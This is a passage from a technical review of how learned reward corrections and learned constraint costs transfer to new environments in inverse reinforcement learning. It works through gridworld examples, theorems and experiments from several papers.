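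The appendix has a larger example, a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left and earns 10 for reaching the top left, with a discount factor of 0.7. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden. Without a correction, the agent would go straight up through it, but a correction of −3 in that cell makes it better to go around. The new environment raises the reward to 20 and makes some moves random. The table compares going straight up with going around from the cell just below the forbidden one, with the −3 correction in every row. The table's middle row, which is not in the paper, shows the effect of changing only the reward.

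| Environment | Go up through the forbidden cell | Go around |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pays 10, all moves certain | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Goal pays 20, all moves certain | 6.80 | 4.80 |
| Goal pays 20, some moves random | 6.80 | 4.05 |

Doubling the goal's reward makes the agent enter the forbidden cell, even when the dynamics stay the same. Taking the shortcut gains the agent about a quarter of the goal's reward, so a correction of −3 keeps it out only while that reward is below about 12.

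Theorem 5.3 gives the general condition for this kind of failure. With the correction, the forbidden action falls short of the expert's action by some margin in the old environment. If the new rewards and dynamics favor the forbidden action by more than that margin, and it also overtakes the other alternatives, the agent will choose it. On the grid, the margin is about 0.50, and the values in the table imply a shift of about 3.26. (The paper prints a shift of 3.70, which doesn't match its own values but would lead to the same choice.)

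The theorem nearly restates what it means to choose the best action. It identifies which corrections fail in a given new environment but doesn't prove that all of them do. For example, a correction of −100 on the same grid also explains the expert's behavior, and it would keep the agent out of the forbidden cell when the reward for reaching the goal is 20.

### What carries over with a learned cost

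Lemma 5.2 gives the corresponding guarantee for constraint learning with bans. If an action is forbidden in both environments and would earn more reward than the expert's action in both, any cost function that explains the expert in the old environment also prevents that action in the new one. This is because an avoided action with a higher reward must have a positive cost, and under a ban, any positive cost rules the action out. A cost of 0.01 is as effective as a cost of 100, so a larger reward can't outweigh it.

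The lemma doesn't guarantee safety throughout the new environment, because it doesn't cover places like the corner of the nine-cell grid, which was no use to the old expert but may matter in a new task.

The proof also has a gap: it assumes that the avoided action itself has a cost. To explain the expert, taking that action and then continuing as the expert would must lead to more cost, but the cost could come later. Suppose a robot may not use a certain gate, and the gate is the only way into a yard. A cost for being in the yard explains the robot's behavior as well as a cost for using the gate. If the gate opens onto a street in a new environment, a robot with the yard cost will go through it. A new task can have the same effect even if the dynamics stay the same. If the learned cost applies only to the spot in the yard where the old expert would have gone, a robot rewarded for reaching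 another spot can use the gate at no learned cost. The lemma holds if the learner puts the cost on the forbidden action itself.

Theorem 5.7 turns from safety to performance. It limits how much a learned cost ĉ can lose when the true constraint is the same in both environments. In the form that the proof supports, apart from one correction described below, the limit is

(2/η) max{d² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ}

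Here ε₁ is the loss under the new reward and the old dynamics, θ is the largest angle between the shapings for the old dynamics and those for the new, and d is the distance between the learned and true costs, ignoring shaping. The constants η and σ (not the σ in the query bound) depend on the environment. The learned cost therefore transfers well if ε₁ is small and the dynamics hardly change.

The proof supports a weaker theorem than the published one. The published version divides the first term by 2, which the proof doesn't justify, and leaves out the new task's multiplier λ′. The proof compares the reward r′ − λ′ĉ with r′ − λ′c, which differ by λ′ times the error in the cost, so d should be multiplied by λ′. The missing multiplier matters most when the reward rises, because λ′ usually rises with it and magnifies any error in the learned cost.

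The constant σ can also be very small. With a discount factor of 0.7, rewards up to 15 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, even a tiny ε₁ is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The theorem also uses a finite multiplier, which an entropy-regularized agent doesn't have under a ban. And it bounds a loss in the penalized objective instead of the number of violations.

### When the constraint has a budget

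Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for learned costs doesn't extend to budgets. Under a budget, the size of the cost matters, and new dynamics can expose an error in it. In their example, entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring a discount that affects all the numbers equally), so the direct path through the cell is not allowed. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well because it also exceeds the budget.

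In the new environment, the step into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. Under the learned function, the direct path now has an expected cost of 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent takes it. The true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the budget, so the agent breaks the constraint.

A learned cost still has one advantage over a correction when only the reward changes. Yue and colleagues show that changing the reward directly alters how a correction compares two actions, but affects a cost function only through the dynamics and the policy. They tested this in one of the gridworlds, with a budget of 0.015 and a true cost of 1 for entering a forbidden cell. The correction came from a task in which the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

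| Reward at the new goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned cost | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The budget in this test nearly bans entering forbidden cells. With a discount factor of 0.7, entering one on the third move after the start counts as 0.343 toward the budget, so the agent could do it on only about 4% of trips.

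### The transfer experiments

The main experiments used four seven-by-seven gridworlds with forbidden cells. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in every original environment and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, where the chance of a random move also rose from 5% to 10%. In these new environments, the policies trained with reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while the policies trained with learned costs had a cost near zero and about the same reward as the expert. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

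These changes are especially likely to leave a correction too small. The goal is the only source of reward, so multiplying its reward by 15 also multiplies the gain from any shortcut by 15. A correction that was just large enough in the original environment would then be one fifteenth of the necessary size, even if the moves hadn't become more random. The experiments show that this failure happens in practice, but not how common it would be under ordinary changes of task.

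The test on a simulated robot, Half Cheetah, involved a smaller change. The robot's x-position was again limited to at least −3. In the new environment, rewards were only 10% higher, and observations had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward correction came from IRL-Base, a method from Hugessen and colleagues. In the original environment, IRL-Base learned to avoid violations faster than the constraint learner did, but its correction no longer kept the robot safe in the new one, and the constraint learner's learned cost transferred better.

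This result is harder to interpret. A 10% increase in reward would outweigh a correction only if the correction had been barely sufficient, and the noise may have contributed. IRL-Base also clips the learned cost to a fixed range, and the researchers didn't test IRL-Plus, the improved version without clipping. They again used three seeds.

### Does this contradict the claim of lossless transfer?

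Hugessen and colleagues claim that learning a constraint by ordinary IRL loses nothing in transfer, while Yue and colleagues find that what IRL learns can become unsafe in a new environment. The findings differ because they concern different uses of the learned function. Yue and colleagues add it to the new reward at its original weight, whereas Hugessen and colleagues propose using it as the cost in a new CMDP and letting the solver find a new multiplier.

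In the two-column grid, a reward correction of −3 in the forbidden cell fails to keep the agent out when the goal's reward is 20. If the learner instead treats the 3 as a cost with a budget of zero, the agent stays out whether the goal's reward is 20 or 20,000. The learner had found the right cell but failed because it treated the penalty there as something a larger reward could outweigh.

The same is true of the pump with its limit of one half, as long as the budget equals the expert's total under the learned cost. A cost learned from either task then limits the pump to half the time in both tasks.

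Yue and colleagues therefore refute the idea that a learned correction can safely be added to a new reward, but they do not refute the claim Hugessen and colleagues make. Testing that claim would have required training a third policy in each new environment, with the correction as a constraint. Yue and colleagues trained only two, so their evidence that constraints transfer better than corrections is also evidence for using a correction as a constraint.

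But not every correction can serve as a constraint. The correction Δr = −r, which cancels the task reward, also fits Yue and colleagues' definition. On the grid, it is a cost of 10 at the goal. With a budget of zero, this would forbid the agent from reaching the goal but allow it to enter the forbidden cell. The entropy bonus that Hugessen and colleagues use rules this out, but the claim of lossless transfer depends on such restrictions.

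### Fixed weights when the cost is known

Other researchers have studied training with fixed penalties when the designer already knows what to penalize. Their results help separate choosing the size of a penalty from inferring what is forbidden.

*Position* argues that penalty coefficients rarely transfer between tasks or network designs, because their effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the objective. A constraint level, such as "at least half the parameters must be zero", keeps its meaning when the task or network changes. In an experiment with that constraint, finding the right coefficient took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the Lagrangian method did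 so over a wide range of settings. Both experiments test how hard it is to find a coefficient for a single task, and the paper bases its argument about transfer on earlier work.

The paper also has an example in which a fixed penalty makes the correct answer the worst choice, rather than leaving the learner indifferent. The learner chooses x between 0 and π/2 to minimize cos x, while sin x must stay at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6 and the multiplier is about 0.58. With that multiplier as a fixed penalty on sin x, the objective is 1.15 at π/6, its highest value in the range, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2. This can't happen in a CMDP where the agent may use any randomized policy, because expected reward and cost are then linear in the occupancy measure. It can happen when the agent is limited to the policies a neural network can represent.

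The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the units of the cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that tries to explore a grid as evenly as possible while avoiding holes. When the researchers reduced the cost of falling into a hole, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results. They recommend choosing the weight based on the scales of the reward and the cost.

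The training algorithm can also change the effect of a weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests fixed weights in a gridworld with lava and a battery that the agent must manage. The method trains an agent by comparing several attempts at the same task. When the researchers added the penalties to the reward before the comparison, a lava weight of only 0.01 kept the agent out of the lava almost as well as any other weight. This is probably because the algorithm rescales the differences between attempts, so even a tiny penalty can decide which attempt counts as better.

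When they instead scored the reward and each penalty separately and then combined the scores, the agent reached the goal more often. But adding a battery penalty of 0.1 made the same lava weights, up to 0.5, less effective at keeping the agent out of the lava, even though the lava was as dangerous as before.
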